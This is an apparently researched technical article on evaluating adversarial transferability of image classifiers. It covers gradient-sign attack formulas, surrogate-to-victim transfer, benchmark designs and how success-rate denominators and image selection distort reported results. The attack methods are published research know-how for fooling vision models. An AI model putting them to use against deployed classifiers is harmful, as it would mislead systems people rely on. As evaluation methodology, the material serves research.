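# Measuring Adversarial Transferability: Evaluation Protocols and Benchmarks

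## How a transfer experiment works

Adversarial transferability is the tendency of an image that fools one image classifier to fool others too. An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most research on transfer uses ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs with a standard list of 1,000 labels, such as "harp" and "jigsaw puzzle". An attacker can make the network return a wrong label by changing a photograph's pixel values by amounts that a person barely notices. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is called the perturbation.

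How an attacker finds a working perturbation depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute its gradients, which measure how much each pixel value affects the output. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge et al., 2026) sorts black-box attacks by what the attacker uses. Score-based attacks query the model under attack and read its numerical outputs, decision-based attacks query it and read only the final label, and transfer-based attacks do not query it while making the images.

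A transfer attacker crafts adversarial images on a surrogate model, to which they have full white-box access, and then submits the images to a victim model whose gradients they cannot access. Papers also call the surrogate the "substitute" or "source" model. Many call the victim the "target model", but "target" has another meaning below. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023) that the approach appeals to real attackers because the victim's owner sees no stream of failed attempts to flag. Dong, Liao and colleagues suggest in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) that attacks transfer because different models learn similar decision boundaries around the same image.

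The term "black-box" usually slightly overstates how little the attacker knows. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, assume that the attacker knows nothing about the victim except its training data, and they note that nearly all recent work does the same. In practice, the surrogate and the victim are both trained on ImageNet and differ only in architecture and parameters.

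Let $x$ be an image with true label $y$, $x'$ the altered image, and $f$ the victim model. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label, $f(x') \neq y$. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class $t$ in advance and succeeds only when $f(x') = t$. Targeted attacks are harder because many directions of change, including random ones, can lead to some wrong label, but few lead to the chosen one.

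### One experiment from start to finish

For example, in the default set-up of Wang and colleagues' code framework, TransferAttack, experimenters take 1,000 photographs from the dataset of a 2017 adversarial-attack competition and shrink them from 299 by 299 pixels to 224 by 224. Each photograph has a true label and a target label for targeted attacks.

Next they pick a surrogate, by default ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (CNN). They also need a loss function, a number that grows as the model gets the image more wrong. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. A model that gives the right answer 90% probability has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of about 2.3. The attack searches for the image with the highest loss inside a small neighbourhood of the original:

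$$x' = \arg\max_{\|z - x\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_s(z), y)$$

Here $f_s$ is the surrogate and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. No formula gives the maximum directly, so a program approaches it in steps. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss on the surrogate, shifts every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts any total change larger than $\epsilon$ back to $\epsilon$. TransferAttack uses 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

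The experimenters can then save the result as an ordinary image file, which holds only whole-number pixel values, and feed it to a victim model. The victim might be a vision transformer (ViT), a newer kind of network that processes an image as a set of patches. The victim usually prepares images in its own way. For instance, a standard ResNet-50 victim enlarges the image to 256 by 256 pixels and crops out the central 224 by 224 before classifying it, and the attacker is not supposed to know this.

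What remains is counting. Both Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) over $N$ adversarial images as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(f(x'_i) \neq y_i\big)$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a victim mislabelled 412 of 1,000 adversarial images, the ASR would be 41.2%. For a targeted attack the condition becomes $f(x'_i) = t_i$. When $f$ is a victim and not the surrogate, this share is the transfer rate, and every step on the way to it, from the choice of photographs to the final count, can shift it.

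### Measuring the size of a change

A colour image stores three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, and in an ordinary file each is a whole number from 0 to 255. Papers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1, hence fractions such as 8/255. A 224 by 224 image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of these channel values. A norm turns 150,528 separate changes into one number. With $\delta = x' - x$, the two norms in common use are

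$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single channel value. Under a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), a red value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128. Under 16/255 (about 0.063), the range is 104 to 136. All 150,528 values can change by the full budget at once. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), untargeted transfer at 16/255 is the commonly used protocol.

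The L2 norm measures the combined size of all the changes, so the attacker can concentrate them or spread them out. With a budget of 5, the attacker could change 25 channel values from 0 to 1 (since √25 = 5) and leave the rest alone, or move every value by about 3.3 levels out of 255. Li and colleagues test with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and, separately, an L2 budget of 5. These budgets allow quite different changes. An image in which every value moves by 8 levels has an L2 norm of about 12.2, far over the L2 budget.

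### The basic attack formulas

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_s(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ has one entry per channel value, and the sign function discards each entry's magnitude. Each value with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the full $\epsilon$, up if increasing it raises the loss and down otherwise.

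Using the sign of the gradient maximizes the approximate increase in loss. For a small change $\delta$, the loss rises by roughly $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$, where $g$ is the gradient. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, that sum is largest when every $\delta_i$ equals $\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which raises the loss by about $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Each term is tiny, but the total can be large because there are 150,528 of them. This argument assumes that the loss is close to linear over the whole step, as Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured it is for neural networks.

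The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes targeted attacks, in which the target class $t$ replaces $y$ and the plus becomes a minus, because the attacker now wants a low loss on the chosen wrong class.

Kurakin and colleagues, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), turned the single step into many small ones. The usual name for the result is I-FGSM, the iterative fast gradient sign method:

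$$x'_0 = x, \qquad x'_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x'_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_s(x'_k), y)\big)\big\}$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and Clip enforces the budget. On the 0-to-255 scale, the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) has the rule for each channel value as

$$\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'\} = \min\{255,\; x+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x-\epsilon,\; x'\}\}$$

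If a pixel has a value of 250 and the budget is 16, a step to 266 would stay within the budget, but the rule returns 255 because that is the maximum pixel value.

Clipping has more effect when the steps add up to more than the limit. In TransferAttack's untargeted setting, 10 steps of 1.6/255 add up to exactly the limit of 16/255, so a value reaches it only if the gradient keeps the same sign throughout. Li and colleagues run 100 steps of 1/255 with a limit of 8/255, so without clipping a value could move more than twelve times the limit.

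PGD (projected gradient descent) runs the same loop as I-FGSM from a different starting point. Li and colleagues start I-FGSM with zero perturbation and PGD with a random one. Papers use the names loosely, though. Zhao and colleagues call their baseline PGD, but their formula starts from the unmodified image, so a "PGD" row in one paper and an "I-FGSM" row in another can refer to the same algorithm.

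Dong and colleagues saw a dilemma in these methods. FGSM trusts a linear approximation over too long a step and, in their word, "underfits" the surrogate. I-FGSM follows the surrogate's gradient greedily and can settle into a local maximum peculiar to that model, so the image "overfits". Their remedy, MI-FGSM, borrows momentum from neural-network training. It keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along the total:

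$$g_{k+1} = \mu \cdot g_k + \frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_s(x'_k), y)}{\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_s(x'_k), y)\|_1}, \qquad x'_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x'_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1})\big\}$$

The total starts at zero. The denominator is the gradient's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and it keeps a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. (Zhao and colleagues write the update without this denominator.) The decay factor $\mu$ controls how long earlier gradients influence the total. When $\mu = 0$, the method reduces to I-FGSM.

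Suppose three successive normalized gradients at one channel value are +3, +2 and −4 in some small unit. I-FGSM moves the value up twice and then down. With $\mu = 1$, the running totals are 3, 5 and 1, so MI-FGSM moves it up all three times. For an L2 budget, Dong and colleagues replace the sign of $g_{k+1}$ with $g_{k+1}$ divided by its L2 norm.

The attacker may also use several surrogates at once, because an image that fools many known models should be more likely to fool an unknown one. Dong and colleagues average the models' logits (the raw class scores a network produces before converting them to probabilities) and run MI-FGSM on the average.

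### What later attacks change

Most newer attacks keep this loop and change one part of it. Zhao and colleagues list four parts that can be changed: the gradient update (where momentum is added), the input, the loss and the surrogate. Attacks that use a trained generator instead of the loop form a fifth family.

Input augmentation alters the image before each gradient computation, so that the perturbation has to work on more than one exact arrangement of pixels:

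- DI (diverse inputs) randomly resizes the image and pads its edges.
- TI (translation-invariant) shifts the image sideways or up and down. A cheaper approximation leaves the image in place and blurs the gradient.
- SI (scale-invariant) multiplies all the pixel values by a constant.
- Admix blends in a little of a picture from another class.
- VT (variance tuning) adds random noise and corrects the current gradient towards the average gradient of the noisy neighbours.

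At each step, the attacker can make several altered versions of the input, known as input copies, and average their gradients, though more copies require more computation. VT is hard to classify. Zhao and colleagues file it under input augmentation, and Wang and colleagues under gradient-based attacks. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the correction is the neighbourhood's average gradient minus the current gradient. Adding this to the current gradient leaves just the neighbourhood average, which is also what averaging over noisy input copies gives. Both labels are defensible, but a claim that an attack is the best of its family depends on which taxonomy is used.

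Feature-based losses replace cross-entropy with the distance between the surrogate's intermediate-layer responses to the original and adversarial images, and the attack increases that distance. FIA and NAA restrict the loss to the features that matter most to the surrogate's decision, on the view that intermediate features are more alike across models than final class scores.

Some attacks alter or retrain the surrogate. SGM keeps the surrogate's parameters but sends more of the gradient through skip connections, the shortcuts in ResNet-type networks that carry a signal past a block of layers. RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate, one trained on adversarial images to make it resistant to them. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients push an image away from the distribution of ordinary images.

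Generator attacks train a second network to output perturbations, using a loss computed from a fixed classifier. Training needs extra data, but the trained generator can then produce a perturbation for any image in one pass, and clipping brings it within the budget. CDA trains its generator with a variant of cross-entropy, while GAPF uses a loss on intermediate features.

### Five benchmark designs

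Five large comparisons, including the four described here, supply much of the evidence on how such attacks perform. TA-Bench, by Li and colleagues, reports the victim's accuracy on adversarial images, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The Zhao evaluation adds five measures of how visible the perturbation is. TransferAttack, by Wang and colleagues, covers the widest range of attacks. *BlackboxBench*, by Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), puts transfer and query attacks into one codebase and also tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

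*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) evaluates hybrid attacks, in which the attacker optimizes on several surrogates and may then refine the result by querying the victim. The published methods it compares originally used between 3 and 20 surrogates. Its scenarios vary how closely the surrogates resemble the victim and whether the victim is a robust model, giving 17 settings in all.

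| Benchmark | Year | Attacks | Images | Models | Budget | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA-Bench (Li and colleagues) | 2023 | 30+ | 5,000 from ImageNet | 25 surrogates and victims | L∞ 8/255; L2 5 | Victim accuracy |
| Zhao evaluation (Zhao and colleagues) | 2023, revised 2025 | 23 | 5,000 from ImageNet | 4 CNNs and a ViT; 11 defences | L∞ 16/255 | ASR; five visibility measures |
| TransferAttack (Wang and colleagues) | 2026 | 100+ | 1,000, ImageNet-compatible | 8 standard models; 5 defences | L∞ 16/255 | ASR |
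| BlackboxBench (Zheng and colleagues) | 2023 | 30 transfer, 29 query | Transfer tests: 1,000, ImageNet-compatible; 10,000 from CIFAR-10 | Transfer tests: 17 ImageNet victims; 9 CIFAR-10 victims | Untargeted: L∞ 0.03, L2 3. Targeted: L∞ 0.06, L2 6 | Transfer tests: ASR averaged over victims |
| TransferBench (Brau and colleagues) | 2025 | 15 | ImageNet and CIFAR-10 | 11 victims | Norm limit plus a query limit | ASR; average queries per success |

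## Success definitions, denominators and correctness filters

The ASR formula counts every wrong answer on an adversarial image as a success, even if the classifier already misclassified the original image. If a victim model labels a photograph of a harp "loom" both before and after the attack, the formula counts a success even though the attack did not change the label. Researchers treat such images in several incompatible ways, and many report the result under the same name, ASR.

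### The competing measures

Let $D$ be the full set of images, $f_s$ the surrogate and $f_v$ the victim. Most of the measures in use have the same form and differ only in the set of images $S$ over which they average:

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}\big(f_v(x'_i) \neq y_i\big)$$

- Raw victim error uses every image, so $S = D$.
- Victim-correct success uses $C_v$, the images that the victim classified correctly before the attack.
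- Surrogate-conditioned success uses $C_v \cap A_s$, where $A_s$ holds the images whose adversarial versions fool the surrogate.
- All-correct success uses $C_{\text{all}}$, the images that every model in the comparison classified correctly before the attack.

Some papers instead report the rise in error, $R(D) - c$, where $c$ is the victim's clean error. Label change is the share of images in $D$ for which $f_v(x'_i) \neq f_v(x_i)$, so it requires no true labels.

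In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 images, the victim classifies 600 correctly before the attack, so its clean error is 40%. The attack makes the victim misclassify 70 of those 600 and accidentally corrects 10 of the other 400, so the victim is now wrong on 400 − 10 + 70 = 460 images. Of the 600, the attack fools the surrogate on 500, and 65 of those 500 also fool the victim. The other 5 of the 70 fool the victim but not the surrogate. 400 of the 600 are images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly, and the attack makes the victim misclassify 36 of these. On 60 images, the victim's prediction changes from one wrong label to another.

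| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw victim error | 460 / 1,000 | 46.0% |
| Rise in error | 46.0 − 40.0 | 6.0 points |
| Victim-correct success | 70 / 600 | 11.7% |
| Surrogate-conditioned success | 65 / 500 | 13.0% |
| All-correct success | 36 / 400 | 9.0% |
| Label change | (70 + 10 + 60) / 1,000 | 14.0% |

Raw error is almost four times victim-correct success because 390 of the 460 errors were there before the attack. The two are related by

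$$R(D) = (1-c)\,b + c\,(1-r)$$

where $b$ is victim-correct success and $r$ is the share of existing errors that the attack accidentally corrects. In the example, 0.6 × 0.117 + 0.4 × 0.975 = 0.46. A paper that gives only raw error and clean error leaves $r$ unknown. But $r$ cannot be negative, so $b$ must be at least $(R(D) - c)/(1 - c)$, which is 10% here.

In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues define transferability as label change, although elsewhere in the same paper they define a successful untargeted attack by the true label. On images that the victim originally got right, the two definitions agree. On the rest, label change counts the 10 accidental corrections as successes for the attacker, which is hard to defend if the question is how much damage the attack does. It makes more sense as a measure of how unstable the victim's answers are, and it works on photographs that nobody has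 labelled. (Commercial services return labels from their own vocabularies, so there even "wrong" requires a matching rule.)

### The clean-error floor

Clean errors matter most when the victim is adversarially trained, because adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs. Zhao and colleagues chose 5,000 images that four standard CNNs all classify correctly, but did not require the defended models to do so. They do report each model's clean accuracy. Two adversarially trained victims, AT and FD, score 77.8% and 81.4%, so their clean errors are 22.2% and 18.6%. The table below subtracts these errors from the published success rates of five attacks. Four of the attacks use a ResNet-50 surrogate, and the fifth, RFA, uses an adversarially trained one.

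| Attack | "Success" on AT | Rise in error | "Success" on FD | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.1% | −0.1 | 18.6% | 0.0 |
| GAP | 21.7% | −0.5 | 18.2% | −0.4 |
| DI | 22.9% | +0.7 | 19.5% | +0.9 |
| CDA | 26.0% | +3.8 | 22.6% | +4.0 |
| RFA | 62.0% | +39.8 | 53.4% | +34.8 |

PGD did not change the error of either robust model, although its row in the original table, read alone, suggests that about a fifth of its images transfer. DI fooled an undefended DenseNet-121 with 99.0% of its images but added less than one percentage point to the robust models' error. GAP, an early generator attack, corrected slightly more images than it broke. Only RFA raised the error substantially, and every other attack that Zhao and colleagues tested added 4 points or less on both models.

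PGD can cause new errors even when the total number of errors barely changes. On 5,000 images, the AT model went from about 1,110 errors to 1,105. The attack could have caused 5 new errors and corrected 10, or caused 100 and corrected 105. Only victim-correct success, which is measured on the images the model classified correctly before the attack, would distinguish these cases.

The floor also affects some defences that clean up an image before classifying it. DiffPure, which does this with a diffusion model, has a clean error of 8.3%, which accounts for more than half of PGD's 13.1% "success" rate against it. With NRP, a trained purification network, the victim misclassifies 9.8% of clean images but only 2.0% of those attacked with GAP, perhaps because a network trained to remove perturbations damages some images that have none.

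Adversarial training does not always produce this pattern. A third adversarially trained model in the same evaluation, AT2, has a clean error of 23.0% and a PGD score of 61.2%, which is 38.2 points higher.

In the TransferAttack benchmark, Wang and colleagues describe an adversarial example as one that changes a correct answer into a wrong one, but their attack success rate (ASR) formula does not require the victim's original answer to be correct. Plain I-FGSM scores 39.7% on their adversarially trained victim, higher than its 36.5% on an undefended VGG-16. Across 17 of the gradient-based attacks in the table, scores range from 36.5% to 87.8% on VGG-16 but only from 39.7% to 49.7% on the adversarially trained model.

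A high clean error would produce that narrow band, but so would a victim model that most attacks broke to about the same degree. Telling these apart requires the model's clean error on those 1,000 photographs, but the table starts with FGSM and has no row for unmodified images. I-FGSM would have added 1.7 points if the clean error were 38%, and 19.7 points if it were 20%. Without the clean error, the 39.7% doesn't show whether I-FGSM transfers to robust models.

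The "average" column in the same table includes the surrogate, on which I-FGSM scores 99.6%. The attack's published average over all 13 models is 27.7%, but its average over the 12 models that the attacker did not use is 21.7%.

### Targeted success and failures on the surrogate

Targeted attacks have almost no floor on ImageNet, because an unmodified photograph would have to receive, by accident, the one wrong label that the attacker chose. If a model with a 25% clean error spread its mistakes evenly over the 999 wrong classes, that would happen to about 1 image in 4,000. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) can therefore use the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, except those that belong to the target class, without distorting the result much. Those photographs have to be excluded because the victim model would give them the target label without any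 attack.

Researchers can still choose between very different denominators. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019) defines four measures for targeted attacks, all on the set $B$ of images that both the surrogate and the victim originally classify correctly. Let $A$ be the images in $B$ whose adversarial versions the surrogate misclassifies, and $T$ those whose adversarial versions it assigns the target label $t_i$.

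$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\mathbf{1}\big(f_v(x'_i)\neq y_i\big) \qquad \text{uTR} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A}\mathbf{1}\big(f_v(x'_i)\neq y_i\big)$$

$$\text{tSuc} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\mathbf{1}\big(f_v(x'_i)= t_i\big) \qquad \text{tTR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\mathbf{1}\big(f_v(x'_i)= t_i\big)$$

The abbreviations stand for untargeted transfer rate, targeted success rate and targeted transfer rate. The two transfer rates are measured only on images that have already worked on the surrogate, while the other two are measured on every image the attacker started with.

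Inkawhich and colleagues compared a targeted version of MI-FGSM with their own Activation Attack, which pushes the surrogate's intermediate-layer responses towards those of a photograph from the target class. Both attacks used models trained on ImageNet, with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim. The last column, from Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues' *Supplemental Material* (2019), gives the share of images that the surrogate classified as the target class.

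| Attack | Error | uTR | tSuc | tTR | Targeted success on surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted MI-FGSM | 47.75% | 47.76% | 2.25% | 2.25% | 99.99% |
| Activation Attack | 80.58% | 81.77% | 2.57% | 8.63% | 20.08% |

The two attacks have nearly equal tSuc, but the Activation Attack's tTR is almost four times as high as MI-FGSM's. Of the Activation Attack's 10,000 images, about 2,008 receive the target label from the surrogate, and about 173 of those also receive it from the victim. For MI-FGSM, nearly all 10,000 receive the target label from the surrogate, and 225 of those also receive it from the victim. The Activation Attack therefore succeeds on both models with fewer images, despite its higher tTR. Its tSuc is still slightly higher because about 84 other images receive the target label from the victim but not from the surrogate, and tTR excludes these.

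Dividing by surrogate successes therefore raises the score of an attack that often fails on its own surrogate. The effect nearly disappears when the attack almost always succeeds on the surrogate, which is why error and uTR hardly differ in the table. The choice of denominator can also change a ranking when scores are close. With a VGG-19 surrogate trained on CIFAR-10, targeted I-FGSM scores lower than targeted MI-FGSM on tSuc (37.40% against 37.72%) but higher on tTR (41.88% against 41.14%).

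tTR is still useful for an attacker who has only a few attempts, which is the scenario Inkawhich and colleagues propose it for. Such an attacker can test every image on the surrogate, discard the failures and submit the rest, so tTR is the chance that a submitted image works. But the attacker also needs to know how many images will be left to submit, so a paper that reports tTR should also report the surrogate's success rate.

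*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also divides by a white-box success rate, but measures it on the victim. Its normalized rate is the transfer rate divided by the success rate of the same attack run on the victim with full access. If a transfer attack fools a robust victim 20% of the time and the white-box version fools it 40% of the time, the normalized rate is 0.5, the same as for a weak victim with rates of 50% and 100%. This helps to distinguish poor transfer from a victim that is hard to fool. Because the result is a ratio of two rates rather than a share of a set of images, it can exceed 1 if the white-box attack works badly on the victim.

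Error and targeted success can also give different results for the same images, as *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) points out. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested two versions of a feature-based targeted attack. One adds a term that makes the image look less like its original class, and the other a term that rewards any large change in the surrogate's features. When transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG-19, the first version has higher error (91.9% against 81.2%) but lower targeted success (21.7% against 29.0%). The order is the same for all four pairs of models in their 1,000-class test, so the choice between the versions depends on whether the target matters.

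### Requiring every model to be right

The simplest way to remove the clean-error floor is to attack only images that the models already classify correctly. *Shared Vulnerabilities* recommends using one set of images that every model in the comparison gets right, so that no existing error counts as a success. Li and colleagues follow this rule in TA-Bench, where every victim model classifies all 5,000 images correctly before the attack.

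Keeping only the images that every model classifies correctly makes comparisons fair in one respect, because all attacks and victim models are tested on the same images. But those images are not typical. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) applied this filter with seven models, ranging from AlexNet, an early and fairly weak CNN, to two vision transformers. The filter left 19,025 images, or 38% of the validation set. The share kept can never exceed the accuracy of the weakest model.

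An all-correct filter leaves only the easy part of ImageNet, and easy images are probably harder to break. Zheng and colleagues found that query attacks need more queries when an image lies far from the victim's decision boundary. If the same holds for transfer attacks, the filter lowers every success rate. It also benefits inaccurate victims, because it removes the images they misclassify without any attack. A robust model with a 23% clean error, for example, gets a score that doesn't reflect those errors.

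The set also depends on which models are compared. Suppose ten victim models all classify the same 700 images correctly, and a researcher adds an eleventh that classifies only 600 of them correctly. To keep the filter, the researcher has to drop 100 images and recompute every earlier result.

TA-Bench avoids this problem by reporting victim accuracy instead of ASR. Li and colleagues argue that a reasonable ASR often requires every victim to classify the original images correctly, whereas anyone can measure a new model's accuracy on the existing adversarial images. They average accuracy over victims for each surrogate, then report the mean, best and worst of those averages across surrogates. The two metrics are equivalent for the current victims, which all classify the original images with 100% accuracy, so 55% accuracy on the adversarial images means an ASR of 45%. A new victim may misclassify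 some of the original images. If its accuracy under attack is 55%, the attack lowered it by 40 percentage points if its clean accuracy was 95%, but by only 15 if it was 70%. Reporting accuracy avoids refiltering the images but still counts errors the new model makes without an attack, so the table also needs to include its clean accuracy on the same images.

Filtering separately for each pair of models keeps more images than requiring every model to classify each image correctly. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) drew 15,000 photographs for each surrogate and victim that both models classify correctly. They attacked each photograph towards five random target classes, for 75,000 attacks per table entry. Adding a victim would not change the other results. However, each column of their table uses a different selection of images, so although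 comparing attacks within a column is sound, part of any difference between victims may come from the photographs.

Victim-correct success has a milder form of the same weakness, because an inaccurate victim gets an easier set of images than an accurate one. It still seems the best single figure for most purposes. It measures how often the attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, which is what most readers want to know, and adding another model does not change it. Reporting clean error beside it also shows how many images the filter removed.

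### How wrong the wrong labels are

Every untargeted measure so far treats all wrong labels alike. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred kinds of dog, so an attack can count as successful even if it only changes the predicted label from one terrier breed to another.

Ozbulak and colleagues examined 289,244 adversarial examples that had transferred between their seven models. For 71.1% of them, the wrong label was already among the victim model's top five classes for the unmodified photograph. The correct class takes one of those five places, so these wrong labels came from just four of the 999 possible wrong classes. The researchers also grouped classes using WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings on which ImageNet's labels are based, and counted how often the wrong label stayed within the original class's group. The last column below shows the share that would stay if errors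 were spread evenly over all the other classes.

| Original group | Classes in group | Wrong label in same group | Expected from even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Crustacean | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% |
| Hoofed mammal | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |

As expected, errors stay within larger groups more often, but even in the smallest groups they do so far more often than if they were spread evenly. Ozbulak and colleagues call many of these results plausible misclassifications, and doubt that confusing two brown dogs deserves the same weight as misreading a road sign for a self-driving car. If their 71.1% figure applied to an attack with an ASR of 41.2%, only about 12% of all its images would receive a label from outside the victim's original top five.

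Their procedure may exaggerate the closeness. They stopped each attack at the first iteration that made the image adversarial, and an image that has only just crossed a decision boundary is likely to be in a neighbouring class. An attack that uses all its steps might reach a more distant class. On the other hand, their PGD budget was 38/255, more than twice the usual 16/255, which gave the attack ample scope to produce more distant errors.

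*Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) similarly reports that, after attacks made directly on a model, the highest-ranked labels are generally close to the original in both appearance and meaning. It also describes exceptions in which GoogLeNet, a CNN, confused objects with similar visual patterns but quite unrelated meanings.

The terrier error is still an error, and it counts in full if a researcher wants to know whether a small perturbation can change a model's output. But plain ASR on ImageNet overstates the attacker's success when the goal is to estimate harm, and the share of errors in which the predicted class falls outside the original group would be a better guide. Some tests of multimodal systems go further and use a language model to score how similar two answers are.

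A related question is whether the surrogate and the victim make the same mistake. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, took images that both models originally got right and that then fooled the surrogate into some wrong class $y_1$. Each image falls into one of three groups:

- unfooled, if $f_v(x') = y$
- same mistake, if $f_v(x') = y_1$
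- different mistake, if $f_v(x')$ is any other class.

The three shares add up to 100%, and the shares for the two kinds of mistake add up to the surrogate-conditioned success rate. When a targeted attack has reached its target on the surrogate, a "same mistake" is a targeted transfer.

Waseda and colleagues tested 2,000 images from each of three ten-class datasets, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Most of the images that fooled the victim produced the same mistake in both models, and the share of same mistakes correlated with the overall transfer rate at above 0.99. But on STL-10, a targeted single-step attack produced about 20% different mistakes even between two models with the same architecture and initial weights. Larger perturbations produced more same mistakes without reducing the share of different ones.

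Their explanation relies on non-robust features, which are patterns in an image that help a model predict the class but mean nothing to a person. One perturbation can carry such patterns for both "dog" and "frog", and two models that weigh the patterns differently will give different wrong answers.

The same-mistake rate also depends on the denominator. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) had already described a "same mistake effect", but measured it only among images that both models misclassify. If 40% of images do not fool the victim, 45% cause the same mistake and 15% cause a different one, then Waseda and colleagues' same-mistake ratio is 45%, while the 2016 measure is 45/60, or 75%. The number of classes also affects the rate. If two models that are both wrong picked wrong labels evenly at random, they would agree one time in nine on a ten-class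 dataset and one time in 999 on ImageNet. ImageNet also has many similar classes, such as breeds of terrier, that the models can disagree over.

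## Which images are attacked, and how many

Transfer rates can differ between two experiments that use the same models, attack and success rule but different source images. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku et al., 2021) measured this effect on seven models: five CNNs (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two vision transformers (ViT-B and ViT-L). As in the group's study of plausible misclassifications, the source images were the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that all seven models classify correctly.

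They attacked the photographs with PGD, MI-FGSM and CW. The CW (Carlini-Wagner) attack searches for the smallest L2 change that fools the model instead of filling a fixed L∞ budget. Each attack targeted a random wrong class, but any wrong answer from another model counted as a transfer. Seven models form 42 surrogate-victim pairs, so each photograph could transfer up to 42 times per attack. Across all pairs and photographs, MI-FGSM transferred in about 67% of cases, PGD in 22% and CW in 14%. Averaged over the three attacks, 585 photographs transferred fewer than 5 times and 1,743 transferred more than 25 times.

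These rates were measured under conditions that favor the attacker. The perturbation budget was large, at 38/255. The researchers also checked the other six models at every step of the attack, which a real transfer attacker cannot do, and kept the smallest change that worked.

### Fragile and hard photographs

Ozbulak and colleagues looked for photographs whose predicted labels change easily, using simple alterations instead of attacks. They added uniform noise, added Gaussian noise, or shifted every pixel value by the same amount, all within 38 levels out of 255. These alterations changed the prediction of at least one of the seven models for 9,615 photographs, about half, which the researchers called fragile. They called the other 9,410 hard. The criterion for "fragile" is loose, since one changed prediction in many attempts was enough, but PGD images made from the fragile photographs still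 transferred much more often than those made from the hard ones.

The ratio $Q$ of the second-highest class probability to the highest is an indicator that takes less computation, since it needs only the model's output on the unmodified photograph. $Q$ is 0.5 if a model gives "harp" 60% and the next class 30%, and about 0.01 if it gives them 95% and 1%. The correlation between $Q$ and the number of transfers was 0.58 for PGD, 0.57 for CW and 0.42 for MI-FGSM. The table shows average transfer rates from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50.

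| Attack | All 19,025 photographs | Tenth with lowest $Q$ | Tenth with highest $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 29.4% | 7.4% | 69.2% |
| CW | 15.0% | 1.7% | 48.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 68.2% | 53.2% | 81.7% |

The choice of photographs changes the gaps between attacks as well as their scores. MI-FGSM leads PGD by 45.8 points on the photographs with the lowest $Q$ but by 12.5 on those with the highest. The three attacks rank the same in both groups, but a paper that reports only the size of an improvement could get very different results depending on which group it uses.

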